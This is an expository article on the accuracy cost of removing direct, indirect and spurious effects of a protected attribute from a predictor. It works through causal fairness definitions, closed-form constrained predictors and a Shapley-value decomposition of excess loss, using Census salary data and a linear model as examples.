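# The accuracy cost of removing direct, indirect and spurious effects from a predictor

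## The question and the causal terms it needs

Organisations use statistical models to help set salaries, grant credit and decide which defendants to release. Such a model, or predictor, is a function that takes recorded facts about a person and returns an estimate of some outcome. The average estimate often differs between groups such as men and women. Researchers in algorithmic fairness study where that difference comes from, whether to remove it, and how removing it affects the accuracy of the estimates.

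A model that predicts salaries may give men higher predictions than women partly because it uses sex itself, so that a man and a woman alike in every other recorded respect receive different figures. Another part of the difference may run through education and occupation, which sex influences. The rest may come from age or race. Sex causes neither, but the men in a workforce may be older on average than the women, and older employees may earn more. An employer could remove any one of these parts and keep the others, but the predictions would lose some accuracy. Plečko and Bareinboim (2024), in *Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Offs*, measured the loss from removing each part. In US Census records from 2018, removing the part that runs through education, work and family status reduced accuracy the most. Defining these removals precisely requires some causal terms.

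### The standard fairness model

*Causal Fairness Analysis* (Plečko and Bareinboim, 2022) introduced the standard fairness model, a template for such problems in which every variable has one of a few roles.

| Symbol | Role | In the Census salary data |
|---|---|---|
| $X$ | protected attribute | sex |
| $Z$ | confounders | age, race, nationality |
| $W$ | mediators | marital and family status, education, details of the job |
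| $Y$ | outcome | yearly salary |
| $\hat Y$ | prediction | predicted salary |

Arrows run from $X$ to $W$, from $X$ to $Y$ and from $W$ to $Y$. The confounders $Z$ have arrows into $W$ and $Y$. A dashed double-headed arrow between $Z$ and $X$ means that the two are associated but $X$ does not cause $Z$. The prediction has arrows from $X$, $Z$ and $W$, and whoever builds the model decides how it depends on them.

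The assumptions are in the missing arrows, which rule out influences that drawn arrows would only allow. There is no arrow from $X$ to $Z$, so sex must not affect any variable in $Z$. The only dashed arrow is between $X$ and $Z$, which excludes other hidden common causes. If an unrecorded trait such as ambition led people both into certain occupations and to higher pay, the calculations below would attribute its influence to occupation. The model does not restrict how variables within $Z$ or within $W$ affect one another. An analyst need not decide whether education affects marriage or the reverse, only that both are mediators.

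### Structural equations and counterfactuals

Each arrow stands for an input to an equation. For salaries,

$$W = f_W(X, Z, U_W), \qquad Y = f_Y(X, Z, W, U_Y),$$

where $U_W$ and $U_Y$ collect whatever else makes people differ, such as talent or luck. A counterfactual is a recalculation. Hold a person's $Z$ and $U$ fixed, replace their sex by $x$, and work through the equations again in order. The mediator value that comes out is $W_x$ and the salary is $Y_x$. With $x_0$ for women and $x_1$ for men, $W_{x_0}$ is the education and occupation that a person would have had as a woman. For an actual woman, that is simply what she has.

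The notation also allows mixtures. $Y_{x_1, W_{x_0}}$ is the salary that results when the pay equation has "man" as its input for sex, while education and occupation are those the same person would have had as a woman. Nobody observes this quantity. The definition requires only that the equations give a value for these mixed inputs, not that anyone could change a person's sex.

Admissions to the University of California, Berkeley, make a small worked example. Men were 14 percentage points more likely than women to get in. Plečko and Bareinboim write $D$ for the department (1 for sciences, 0 for arts and humanities) and model the process as

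$$P(D=1) = 0.5 + \lambda X, \qquad P(Y=1) = 0.1 + \alpha X + \beta D.$$

The gap between the groups is $\alpha + \lambda\beta$. With $\alpha = 0$, $\lambda = 0.2$ and $\beta = 0.7$, it equals 0.14, which matches the data. So a 14-point gap can arise even when the admissions office gives sex no weight, because men apply more often to the departments that admit more people. An analyst who sees only the gap cannot tell this university from one with $\alpha = 0.14$ and no difference between departments.

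### Direct, indirect and spurious effects

Pearl (2013), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, a paper first presented in 2001, used mixed counterfactuals to define direct and indirect effects for equations of any form. Plečko and Bareinboim set a spurious effect beside them. For a numerical outcome such as salary the definitions are

$$\mathrm{NDE}_{x_0,x_1}(Y) = E[Y_{x_1,W_{x_0}}] - E[Y_{x_0}]$$

$$\mathrm{NIE}_{x_1,x_0}(Y) = E[Y_{x_1,W_{x_0}}] - E[Y_{x_1}]$$

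$$\mathrm{NSE}_{x}(Y) = E[Y \mid x] - E[Y_{x}]$$

The N stands for "natural", meaning that each person's mediators take the values they would have taken under the stated sex, rather than a level the analyst fixes for everybody.

The natural direct effect of sex on pay is the rise in average pay when the input to the pay equation changes from "woman" to "man" while everyone keeps the education and occupation they would have had as women. Pearl tied this effect to American employment law, citing a 1996 ruling in which the test was whether the employer would have acted the same way towards a person of another race or sex with all else equal.

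The natural indirect effect is the change in average pay when everyone is paid by the men's rule, but their education and occupation switch from what they would have had as men to what they would have had as women. It is negative if women end up in worse-paid occupations.

The natural spurious effect for men compares actual men with an imaginary population in which everyone is a man. Sex is the same in both groups, so only $Z$ can differ. For example, actual men may be older than the population as a whole. Women have their own spurious effect, computed the same way.

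These quantities account for the whole group gap, the difference between the groups' averages. By definition $E[Y \mid x] = E[Y_x] + \mathrm{NSE}_x(Y)$. Subtract the women's version of this from the men's, then add and subtract the mixed term $E[Y_{x_1,W_{x_0}}]$, and the result is

$$E[Y \mid x_1] - E[Y \mid x_0] = \mathrm{NDE}_{x_0,x_1}(Y) - \mathrm{NIE}_{x_1,x_0}(Y) + \mathrm{NSE}_{x_1}(Y) - \mathrm{NSE}_{x_0}(Y).$$

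The indirect effect has a minus sign because it runs from men to women, while the direct effect runs from women to men. In a linear model, as Pearl pointed out, reversing the direction only flips the sign, and the direct and indirect effects add up in the ordinary way. In other models, reversing the direction can also change the size of the effect. Suppose that the Berkeley rule were $P(Y=1) = 0.1 + 0.7XD$, so that applying to a science department helped only men. The gap would be 49 points. The direct effect from women to men is $0.7 \times 0.5 = 0.35$ and the indirect effect from men to women is $-0.7 \times 0.2 = -0.14$. Subtracting the second from the first gives the 49 points. An indirect effect computed from women to men would be zero, since the choice of department makes no difference for women, and 14 points of the gap would be unaccounted for.

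None of this would be much use if it required the equations themselves, which nobody has. Under the assumptions of the standard fairness model, ordinary data are enough. Berarducci, Rossetto and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Causal Fairness Analysis with LLM-Generated Reporting*, list the formulas, and for salaries the one for the direct effect becomes

$$\sum_{z,w} \big(E[Y \mid x_1,z,w] - E[Y \mid x_0,z,w]\big)\, P(w \mid x_0, z)\, P(z).$$

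This is the average difference in pay between men and women who share the same background, education and occupation, with each combination of education and occupation weighted by how common it is among women of that background.

In the 2018 Census data, men earned about \$14,000 a year more than women. Plečko and Bareinboim estimated the direct effect at \$9,980, the indirect effect at \$5,126 and the spurious effect at −\$1,675, with margins of error of roughly \$800 to \$1,050. They used group-specific versions of the effects, averaging the direct and indirect effects over women instead of over everyone. Such versions are common in later work, including *Causally Fair Generation with Large Language Models* (2026), which applies the same diagram to language models. The three figures are not quite consistent. They add up to \$13,431, but the matching decomposition subtracts the spurious effect,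 which would give \$16,781. The sign of the spurious effect is therefore doubtful, though the direct effect is the largest of the three either way.

A split like this also depends on which variables are treated as confounders and which as mediators. Berarducci and colleagues examined the sex gap in low income in the Adult dataset, an older set of census records. With education as the only confounder and working hours as the only mediator, the direct effect accounted for about 16 of the gap's 19 percentage points. When they used relationship status and native country as confounders and hours and occupation as mediators, the gap was 17 points and 97% of it was spurious, nearly all through relationship status. The Census analysis instead treats marital and family status as mediators.

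### The causally fair predictor

The same definitions apply to a prediction, with $\hat Y$ in place of $Y$. The predictor with the lowest mean squared error is the conditional average $E[Y \mid x,z,w]$. Plecko and Bareinboim (2024) proved in *Mind the Gap* that, under the standard fairness model, this predictor's direct, indirect and spurious effects equal those of the outcome. For the direct effect, this is because the formula depends on the outcome only through that conditional average. A well-fitted salary model with no constraints therefore reproduces the direct, indirect and spurious parts of the existing gap.

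A causally fair predictor departs from this along chosen pathways only. Let $S$ be the set of pathways to constrain. Plečko and Bareinboim define the predictor $\hat Y^S$ as the function $f(X,Z,W)$ that solves

$$\min_f\; E[L(Y, f(X,Z,W))] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathrm{Eff}(f) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if the pathway is in } S \\ \mathrm{Eff}(Y) & \text{if it is not,} \end{cases}$$

where $L$ is the loss and $\mathrm{Eff}$ stands in turn for the direct effect, the indirect effect and the spurious effect in each of the two groups. If $S$ contains only the direct pathway, the predictions may show no direct effect of sex, while education and occupation must transmit exactly as large a difference as they do in real salaries.

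These requirements apply to averages, so they are weaker than they sound. In a hiring example from *Causal Fairness Analysis*, being male raises a younger applicant's chance of a job by 20 percentage points and lowers an older applicant's by 20. With equal numbers of younger and older applicants, the natural direct effect is zero, although sex affects every applicant's chance.

Earlier work on path-specific fairness set the barred effects to zero and did not constrain the others. In *Reconciling Predictive and Statistical Parity*, Plečko and Bareinboim also required each allowed effect on the prediction to match the corresponding effect on the outcome, to stop a model from amplifying a pathway it may use. For example, a salary model barred from using sex directly could recover some accuracy by giving occupation extra weight. The sex gap through occupation would then be larger in predicted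 pay than in actual pay.

Turning scores into yes-or-no decisions can also amplify a gap. Plecko and Bareinboim imagine an employer that used to hire 49% of female applicants and 51% of male applicants. If sex is the only input, the most accurate yes-or-no prediction is "no" for every woman and "yes" for every man, so a gap of 2 points becomes one of 100. In a variant with a mediator, men are 20 points more likely than women to hold a PhD, and a PhD raises anyone's chance of being hired from 10% to 60%, which produces a hiring gap of 10 points. If the employer now hires everyone whose predicted chance exceeds one half, it hires only the PhD holders, and the gap doubles to 20 points.

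The matching rule forbids reducing a permitted effect as well as increasing it. In a legal case that Plečko and Bareinboim invented as an illustration, male employees sue because a new pay system has cut their salaries. The court forbids any direct effect of sex but lets the company use job qualifications, on the ground that the business needs them. Qualifications must then carry the same indirect effect of sex as they did under the old salaries. This makes past pay the benchmark, so if the old system overpaid certain qualifications because men tended to hold them, the rule preserves the overpayment. *Tuning Derivatives for Causal Fairness in Machine Learning* (2026) builds on both requirements but points out that they are hard to apply to a continuous attribute, because they compare two values at a time and such an attribute has infinitely many pairs.

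### Loss measures

Three measures of loss recur in this literature. Mean squared error, $E[(Y-\hat Y)^2]$, is the average squared difference between outcome and prediction. Its square root, the root mean squared error, is in the units of the outcome. Plečko and Bareinboim predict the logarithm of salary for the Census data, so a root mean squared error of 0.1 corresponds to misjudging pay by roughly 10%. For yes-or-no outcomes such as reoffending, they use the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen person who reoffends has a higher score than a randomly chosen person who does not. The AUROC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking, so the loss is one minus the AUROC.

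The excess loss of a constraint is the loss of the best predictor that satisfies it minus the loss of the best unconstrained predictor. Its size depends on the measure. If mean squared error rises from 1.00 to 1.21, the excess is 0.21, but in root mean squared error it is 0.10. Lowering every prediction by the same amount doesn't change AUROC, which depends only on the ranking, but can increase squared error substantially.

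Excess loss cannot be negative, because every function that satisfies the constraint is also available to the unconstrained search. It is zero when the unconstrained optimum already satisfies the constraint. In the Berkeley model with $\alpha = 0$, for example, banning the direct effect does not increase the loss. *Embracing Contradiction* (2025) accordingly uses the term "trade-off" only where the constraint strictly lowers the best achievable accuracy.

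The argument holds only if the constrained and unconstrained models share the same population, loss and family of functions, and each is a true optimum. Real models are fitted to finite samples, where a constraint sometimes prevents overfitting, and the constrained model can then score better on new data. The unconstrained model is also not guaranteed to do at least as well when it is trained to minimise one loss and evaluated on another measure, such as AUROC. Some of the dispute over whether fairness and accuracy conflict at all comes from studies in which one of these conditions does not hold.

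## Why two effects of equal size can cost very different amounts to remove

In the Census data, the direct effect of sex on pay was about twice as large as the indirect effect, yet removing the indirect effect reduced accuracy more. So the size of an effect is a poor guide to how much removing it reduces accuracy. A model small enough to solve by hand shows why.

### Two effects of 0.5

Let $X$ be 0 for women and 1 for men, with equal numbers of each. Let $W$ be a single mediator, say an index of occupation, and $Y$ be pay in some convenient unit:

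$$W = bX + \text{noise of variance } s^2, \qquad Y = aX + gW + \text{noise of variance } 1.$$

Suppose $a = 0.5$, $b = 0.5$, $g = 1$ and $s = 1$, with normally distributed noise and no confounders. The direct effect of sex on pay is $a = 0.5$. The indirect effect, counted from women to men, is $gb = 0.5$, because being a man raises $W$ by 0.5 and each unit of $W$ raises pay by 1. Without confounders there is no spurious effect, so the group gap is the sum of these two effects, which is 1.

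Among predictors of the form $f = c + \hat a X + \hat g W$, the best has $c = 0$, $\hat a = a$ and $\hat g = g$. Its mean squared error is 1, the variance of the noise in pay.

Now remove the direct effect. This requires $\hat a = 0$. The indirect effect has to stay as it was, so $\hat g = g$. (Unawareness, which means leaving $X$ out and refitting, would let $\hat g$ rise above $g$.) The prediction error is then $aX - c$ plus noise, and the best intercept is $c = a/2$, which splits the error evenly: the model underpredicts men by 0.25 and overpredicts women by 0.25. The excess loss is

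$$a^2\,\mathrm{Var}(X) = \frac{a^2}{4} = 0.0625.$$

To remove the indirect effect instead, set $\hat g = 0$ and keep $\hat a = a$. The error is now $gW - c$ plus noise, and with the best intercept the excess loss is

$$g^2\,\mathrm{Var}(W) = g^2\left(s^2 + \frac{b^2}{4}\right) = 1.0625.$$

The two effects are the same size, and removing either one halves the group gap, but removing $W$ reduces accuracy 17 times as much as removing the direct effect. The unconstrained model explains 56% of the variance in pay, compared with 53% without the direct effect and 8% without $W$.

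Plečko and Bareinboim open their paper with this model but give the predictor no intercept, which doubles the excess loss from removing the direct effect. They also misprint the two ratios of gap reduction to excess loss, and the cross term in the excess loss from removing both effects, which should be $abg$, not $abg/2$. The figures here use the corrected algebra.

### The indirect effect is a product

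The indirect effect on the prediction is $b \times \hat g$, where $b$ is the influence of sex on occupation and $\hat g$ is the weight of occupation in the prediction. Whoever builds the predictor chooses $\hat g$ but cannot change $b$, which schools, families and employers determined before the data were collected. If $b$ is not zero, a predictor of this form can remove the indirect effect only by setting $\hat g = 0$.

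But $\hat g$ also separates people within each group, since some women are in better-paid occupations than other women, and likewise for men. The variance of $W$ is $b^2/4 = 0.0625$ between the groups and $s^2 = 1$ within them. Only the between-group part, about 6% of the total, is related to sex, but setting $\hat g = 0$ discards both parts.

Removing the direct effect involves no such loss. The weight $\hat a$ multiplies $X$, which is the same for everyone in a group, so it cannot distinguish one woman from another. Dropping $X$ therefore removes only information about the difference between the groups.

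Write $I = gb$ for the indirect effect. The cost of dropping $W$ is then

$$I^2\left(\frac14 + \frac{s^2}{b^2}\right).$$

The first term is the accuracy cost of removing a direct effect of the same size. The second depends on how far apart the groups are on the mediator, relative to the spread within each group. Suppose the groups differ on $W$ by a tenth of a standard deviation and each unit of $W$ is worth 5 units of pay. The indirect effect is still 0.5, but the accuracy cost of removing it is 25. If the groups differ by five standard deviations and each unit is worth 0.1, the accuracy cost is 0.07, barely more than for the direct effect. Removing the indirect effect therefore has a high accuracy cost only when the mediator predicts a lot of variation in the outcome that is unrelated to the attribute. That seems likely for mediators like education and occupation, but it depends on the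 data.

Mediator adjustment avoids the problem by replacing each man's $W$ with the value he would have had as a woman, instead of changing the weight on $W$.

### The smallest change that removes one effect

Dropping $W$ is also stricter than the definition of a causally fair predictor requires. The definition constrains averages, and a predictor of any form can satisfy it with a smaller loss of accuracy. *Fair Risk Minimization under Causal Path-Specific Effect Constraints* (Nabi and Benkeser, 2024) derives a closed form for the predictor that loses the least accuracy.

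Their result depends on the fact that an effect on the prediction is a weighted average of predictions. For any such effect there is a function $D$ of a person's recorded facts, called the gradient of the constraint, for which

$$\text{effect}(f) = E[D \cdot f].$$

If $D$ is large for some kind of person, a small change to the predictions for such people moves the effect a lot. Let $f_0$ be the best unconstrained predictor. For squared error, the best predictor with no effect is

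$$f^* = f_0 - \text{effect}(f_0)\,\frac{D}{E[D^2]},$$

and the mean squared change is

$$E[(f^* - f_0)^2] = \frac{\text{effect}(f_0)^2}{E[D^2]}.$$

For the proof, let $h = f_0 - f^*$ be the change in the predictor. To cancel the effect, $h$ must satisfy $E[Dh] = \text{effect}(f_0)$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, $E[Dh]^2 \le E[D^2]\,E[h^2]$, so $E[h^2]$ is at least the squared effect divided by $E[D^2]$, and it reaches that minimum only if $h$ is proportional to $D$. Because $f_0$ is the conditional average of the outcome, its errors are uncorrelated with any function of the recorded facts. The mean squared error of $f^*$ is therefore that of $f_0$ plus $E[h^2]$, so $E[h^2]$ is the excess loss.

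Nabi and Benkeser interpret the formula to mean that predictions should change most where a change does the most to reduce the effect. When $E[D^2]$ is large, the gradient is steep for some people, so the predictor can cancel the effect by changing mainly their predictions. If the gradient has about the same size everywhere, everyone's prediction has to change. The changes average to zero over the population, because any change with a nonzero average could be improved by subtracting that average.

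One of their examples has a single background variable $Z$, spread evenly from −2 to 2, and no mediator. The chance of being a man is $e^Z/(1+e^Z)$, which rises from 12% at $Z = -2$ to 88% at $Z = 2$. The best unconstrained prediction is $0.5 + 0.2Z + 0.75X$, which contains an effect of 0.75. Using the women's formula for everybody removes this effect with an excess loss of 0.28, while the closed-form solution has an excess loss of 0.10. The closed-form solution lowers the prediction by only 0.15 for a man at $Z = 2$, where men are common, but by 1.12 for a man at $Z = -2$, where men are rare. The second reduction is larger than the effect being removed.

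A similar formula holds for yes-or-no outcomes under log loss (the usual loss for predicted probabilities), but with each person's change multiplied by $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is their constrained prediction. Probabilities near 0 or 1 therefore tend to move less.

### Removing one effect while keeping the other

The causally fair predictor has to satisfy several such constraints at once. *Statistical learning for constrained functional parameters in infinite-dimensional models* (Nabi, Hejazi and colleagues, 2024) develops the general theory behind the closed form and covers this case. Each constraint gets its own multiplier, and for squared error the best change to the predictor is a weighted sum of the gradients $D_j$. If $\theta$ lists the required changes in the effects and $G$ is the matrix with entries $E[D_j D_k]$, the excess loss is $\theta^\top G^{-1}\theta$. With a single constraint,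 this is the earlier formula.

In the linear model the gradients depend on one function of the mediator,

$$r(w) = \frac{\text{density of } w \text{ among women}}{\text{density of } w \text{ among men}},$$

which is large for values of $W$ that are common among women and rare among men. The gradients are:

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Direct effect | $2r(W)$ | $-2$ |
| Indirect effect | $2 - 2r(W)$ | $0$ |

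The 2s appear because each group is half of the population. The ratio $r$ reweights men so that their mediators are distributed like women's. This gives the average of the mixed counterfactual, in which men's pay rule is applied to women's occupations. The zero appears because the indirect effect compares two averages of the men's rule, so it doesn't depend on predictions for women.

Let $V$ be the average of $(r(W)-1)^2$ among men. Multiplying out the gradients gives

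$$G = \begin{pmatrix} 4+2V & -2V \\ -2V & 2V \end{pmatrix}, \qquad G^{-1} = \frac{1}{8V}\begin{pmatrix} 2V & 2V \\ 2V & 4+2V \end{pmatrix},$$

and the two costs can be read off the diagonal of $G^{-1}$:

$$\text{remove direct, keep indirect: } \frac{a^2}{4}, \qquad \text{remove indirect, keep direct: } \frac{g^2b^2}{4} + \frac{g^2b^2}{2V}.$$

The smallest accuracy loss from removing the direct effect is still $a^2/4$, so a more flexible predictor does no better than the simple linear one. The best change lowers every man's prediction by $a/2$ and raises every woman's by $a/2$.

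The quantity $V$ is a standard measure of how different two distributions are, the chi-square divergence. *Bayesian Update with Importance Sampling* (2020) gives a formula for normal distributions which, when the two variances are equal, reduces to

$$V = e^{b^2/s^2} - 1.$$

Here $V$ is 0.284, and the accuracy loss from removing the indirect effect is $0.0625 + 0.440$, or about 0.50. This is half the loss from dropping $W$ but eight times the loss from removing the direct effect.

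Both terms have a plain meaning. Removing either effect lowers the group gap by the size of that effect, and lowering the gap by any amount $\Delta$ costs at least $\Delta^2/4$, since on average men's predictions have to move down relative to women's. That accounts for the first term. The second term is the loss of information within groups. The chi-square divergence can also be written as the largest squared difference in averages per unit of variance, a form that appears in *Efficient Mass Matrix Estimation with Gaussian Cooling* (2026), a paper on a different statistical problem:

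$$V = \max_h \frac{\left(E[h(W)\mid \text{women}] - E[h(W)\mid\text{men}]\right)^2}{\mathrm{Var}(h(W)\mid\text{men})}.$$

To cancel an indirect effect of size $I$, the men's rule must change by a function $h$ whose averages over the two groups' mediators differ by $I$. By this formula, the variance of $h$ among men is at least $I^2/V$. Since men are half of the population, the accuracy cost is at least $I^2/(2V)$. When the groups have similar mediators, $V$ is small, so $h$ must vary a lot among men to produce even a small difference in averages.

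The table below shows the excess losses for different values of $b$, with the indirect effect held at 0.5 and $s$ at 1. Removing a direct effect of 0.5 adds 0.06 to the loss in every row.

| $b$ (difference between groups on $W$) | $g$ (weight of $W$) | Dropping $W$ | Cheapest predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5 | 25.06 | 12.50 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.06 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.31 | 0.14 |
| 3 | 0.17 | 0.09 | 0.06 |

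Most of the cost reduction in the last column comes from the one-sided definition. In the second row, a predictor that ignores $W$ for men and uses it in full for women already lowers the cost from 1.06 to 0.56. The optimal predictor does slightly better by using a nonlinear rule for men. For women, it still uses $W$ in full and adds 0.25 to each prediction. Among men, the prediction for someone with an average mediator value falls from 1.00 to 0.54. For a man two standard deviations above that average it falls from 3.00 to 1.56, and for one two standard deviations below it rises from −1.00 to 1.21. So a man with an unusually poor occupation index gets a higher predicted salary than an average man. The indirect effect is zero on average, but it is hard to imagine an employer defending this pay scale or a court accepting it.

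Nabi and Benkeser instead define the indirect effect on the women's rule, and women's predictions are then the ones that lose most of their connection to $W$. Removing the effect under both rules raises the accuracy loss to 0.94, close to the loss from dropping $W$ altogether.

### When the indirect effect is almost zero

Suppose the groups become more alike on the mediator, so that $b$ shrinks while $g$ stays at 1. The indirect effect also shrinks, and one might expect the loss of accuracy from removing it to disappear.

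For small $b$, $e^{b^2/s^2} - 1$ is approximately $b^2/s^2$, so

$$\frac{g^2b^2}{4} \to 0, \qquad \frac{g^2b^2}{2V} \to \frac{g^2s^2}{2}.$$

As $b$ approaches 0, the first term disappears but the second tends to 0.5. With $b = 0.01$, the indirect effect is one hundredth of a unit of pay, yet removing it still has an accuracy cost of 0.50. Removing a direct effect of the same size would have an accuracy cost of 0.000025, which is 20,000 times smaller. At exactly $b = 0$, there is no effect to remove, so the accuracy cost drops to zero.

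The jump again comes from the product of $b$ and the prediction's dependence on $W$. If $b$ is not zero, however small it is, that product is exactly zero only when the prediction does not depend on $W$ (for men, under this definition). An estimate of $b$ from a finite sample will almost never be exactly zero, even if sex has no influence on the mediator. An analyst who insists on an indirect effect of exactly zero could therefore give up a valuable predictor to cancel sampling noise.

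The natural remedy is to bound an effect instead of removing it entirely, a problem Nabi and colleagues also solved. If the unconstrained predictor is already within the bound, the accuracy cost is zero. In a simulation where the true total effect was about −1.27, their procedure returned the unconstrained predictor once the bound was looser than that. The accuracy cost grows with the square of the amount removed, so partial removal loses proportionally less accuracy than full removal. In the original example, cutting the indirect effect from 0.5 to 0.25 has an accuracy cost of 0.13, compared with 0.50 for removing it entirely.

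### When the groups barely overlap

At the other extreme, when $b = 3$, the average man is three standard deviations above the average woman on the mediator. According to the table, removing the indirect effect then reduces accuracy no more than removing a direct effect of the same size. The algebra is correct, but the optimal predictor achieves this in a strange way.

For nearly everyone, removing the indirect effect just lowers men's predictions by 0.25 and raises women's by 0.25. Each unit of the mediator $W$ still adds 0.17 to the prediction for women and for almost all men. The indirect effect nevertheless averages out to zero, because its definition applies the men's rule to women's values of $W$, and very few men have values like those in the lower half of women's. Changing the predictions for those few men barely reduces accuracy but changes the indirect effect a lot. The prediction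 for a man with $W = -2$ rises from 0.17 to 2.16, while a typical man, with $W = 3$, gets 0.75. The upward correction that cancels the indirect effect exceeds 0.5 for only about three men in a million.

A direct effect can also be removed with almost no change to the predictions if the indirect effect is allowed to change. Banning the direct effect alone has an accuracy cost of $a^2/(4+2V)$. With $b = 3$, this is about 0.00002, and a typical man keeps practically his whole premium of 0.5. Requiring the predictor to retain the indirect effect prevents this. The cost returns to $a^2/4$, and every man's prediction shifts by the same amount. This is a second reason for the matching rule, besides the concern about amplifying a permitted pathway.

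Nabi and Benkeser noticed the general pattern and called it a "blessing of positivity violations", positivity being the assumption that every kind of person occurs in both groups. They also noted that the correction barely affects some people and falls mostly on others. They suggest checking who the most affected people are, and considering constraints that must hold at each value of the background variables instead of only on average. Such constraints would have helped in their example with $Z$, but they do nothing in the linear model, where there are no background variables and the people concerned are unusual in their mediators. Requirements that apply to each person, such as counterfactual fairness, do not allow this kind of averaging. *Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport* (2026) derives a closed form for counterfactual fairness.

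Poor overlap also makes estimation harder. To use the closed form, an analyst fits an unconstrained model by any method, estimates the gradient and the effect, and subtracts the correction. The gradient includes the ratio $r(w)$, which is hardest to estimate where men are rarest. The correction is also largest there. Nabi and Benkeser proved that the estimated predictor approaches the optimal one as the sample grows, but they assumed a bounded gradient. With normally distributed mediators, $r(w)$ has no upper bound, so their proof does not cover even the linear model.

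Their simulations used 1,000 artificial datasets at each of five sample sizes from 100 to 1,600. When every component was correctly specified, the predictors approached the best achievable loss and the effect went to zero. When the outcome model was wrong, none of the variants reached the best loss, and two of the four ways of estimating the effect also left some of it in the predictions. One of these was the multiply robust estimator, which statisticians usually prefer because it can stay accurate when part of the model is wrong. It estimated the attribute's effect on the real outcome, but the correction needs the effect on the fitted model's predictions, and the two differ when that model is wrong.

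## How the total loss is divided among the pathways

In the linear model, removing the direct effect of sex on pay adds 0.0625 to the squared error, and dropping the mediator adds 1.0625. Doing both adds 1.25, which is 0.125 more than the sum of the two. This extra loss appears only when both effects are removed, so it is unclear which removal to attribute it to. In a paper in the April 2025 proceedings of the AAAI Conference on Artificial Intelligence, Plečko and Bareinboim divide the whole loss by averaging each removal's added loss over the possible orders of removal.

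### Eight predictors and six orders

The direct, indirect and spurious effects have eight subsets, from the empty set to all three. For each subset $S$ the analyst trains the causally fair predictor $\hat Y^S$, which removes the effects in $S$ and preserves the others. Let $\ell(S)$ be its expected loss. The path-specific excess loss of going from $S$ to a larger set $S'$ is

$$\ell(S') - \ell(S).$$

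The total excess loss is the difference in loss between removing all three effects and removing none. The analyst also records how much the group gap changes.

Each step removes one more effect. An effect can be removed first, second (after either of the other two), or last, so there are four possible steps per effect and twelve in total. Removing all three effects takes three steps, and there are six routes, one for each order of removal.

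The decomposition theorem says that the path-specific excess losses along any route add up to the total excess loss. For the order direct, indirect, spurious,

$$\ell_{\text{all}} - \ell_{\text{none}} = (\ell_{\text{dir}} - \ell_{\text{none}}) + (\ell_{\text{dir,ind}} - \ell_{\text{dir}}) + (\ell_{\text{all}} - \ell_{\text{dir,ind}}).$$

The proof is a telescoping sum. Each intermediate loss appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so only the first and last losses remain. The proof uses no causal assumption and would work for any eight numbers. The parts add up exactly even if the trained predictors violate their constraints, so an exact sum is not evidence that the predictors are right.

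The linear model has no confounders, so four predictors and two orders are enough. With $W$ dropped to remove the indirect effect, the results are:

| Effects removed | Excess loss | Group gap |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 1 |
| direct | 0.0625 | 0.5 |
| indirect | 1.0625 | 0.5 |
| both | 1.25 | 0 |

Subtracting along the two routes gives the cost of each removal:

| Effect | Cost if first | Cost if second | Average | Reduction in gap |
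|---|---|---|---|---|
| direct | 0.0625 | 0.1875 | 0.125 | 0.5 |
| indirect | 1.0625 | 1.1875 | 1.125 | 0.5 |

Removing the direct effect adds three times as much loss when it is done second than when it is done first, because the loss grows with the square of the error. Each group's predictions are off by 0.25 on average after one removal and by 0.5 after both. The squares are 0.0625 and 0.25, so the first removal adds 0.0625 to the loss and the second adds 0.1875. In general, the loss contains a shared term, $agb/2$, and averaging over the two removal orders assigns half of it to each effect.

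The gap, by contrast, falls by 0.5 at every step. This holds for any causally fair predictors, because the group gap is the sum of the direct, indirect and spurious parts and the constraints fix every part. Removing an effect takes away only its own part, whatever the order. If the measured gap reductions for one pathway differ between orders, the trained predictors have not met their constraints or the estimates are noisy. Plečko and Bareinboim compared the measured reductions with the estimated effects in the Census data and in COMPAS, a set of records on criminal defendants in Florida. They found no statistically significant differences, although their error bars came from only ten resamples of each dataset.

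### Why the averages are Shapley values

In the early 1950s the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a rule for dividing a group's joint gains among its members. It credits each member with the gain they bring when they join, averaged over all possible orders in which the members could join one at a time. Plečko and Bareinboim divide the total loss among pathways in the same way, by averaging the loss that removing each pathway adds over all possible orders of removal.

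To see that the formulas match, take $m$ pathways and consider the step that removes pathway $k$ when the set $S$ is already gone. The pathways in $S$ can go in $|S|!$ orders before it, and the remaining ones in $(m-|S|-1)!$ orders after it. There are $m!$ orders overall, so the average for pathway $k$ is

$$\phi_k = \sum_{S \not\ni k} \frac{|S|!\,(m-|S|-1)!}{m!}\,\big[\ell(S \cup \{k\}) - \ell(S)\big],$$

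which is Shapley's formula. For three pathways, the weights are 1/3 for going first, 1/6 for each of the two middle steps and 1/3 for going last.

Economists have long used this rule to divide up inequality or the explanatory power of a regression. *A Practitioner's Note on the Shapley-Owen-Shorrocks Decomposition* (Audoly, McGee and colleagues, 2025) lists four properties that no other rule combines. The shares add up to the total, they do not depend on how the analyst orders the factors, and a factor that never changes the outcome gets nothing. The rule is also linear, so doubling the outcome doubles every share.

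Plečko and Bareinboim mention a simpler alternative that gives all steps equal weight but lacks some of these properties. With three pathways, each of a pathway's four steps would have a weight of 1/4. If the loss rose only once all three effects were removed, each pathway would receive a quarter of the loss, and the remaining quarter would not be assigned to any pathway.

Treating all orders of removal alike is reasonable for dividing up the total loss, but less so for deciding what to remove. The relevant figure for one further removal is the change in loss from the current predictor to the proposed one. If the law already requires an employer to remove the direct effect, removing the indirect effect as well would add 1.1875 to the loss, compared with the average of 1.125. Removing only the direct effect adds 0.0625, which is half that effect's average.

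Researchers had already applied Shapley values to the group gap. *Explaining Algorithmic Fairness Through Fairness-Aware Causal Path Decomposition* (2021) criticises earlier methods that split the gap among a model's input features for ignoring how those features cause one another. It proposes splitting the gap by causal path instead, but notes that these paths alone do not add up to the whole gap because confounders also contribute. Plečko and Bareinboim's innovation was to split the loss, as well as the gap, by pathway, so that the two can be compared.

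### The fairness-utility ratio

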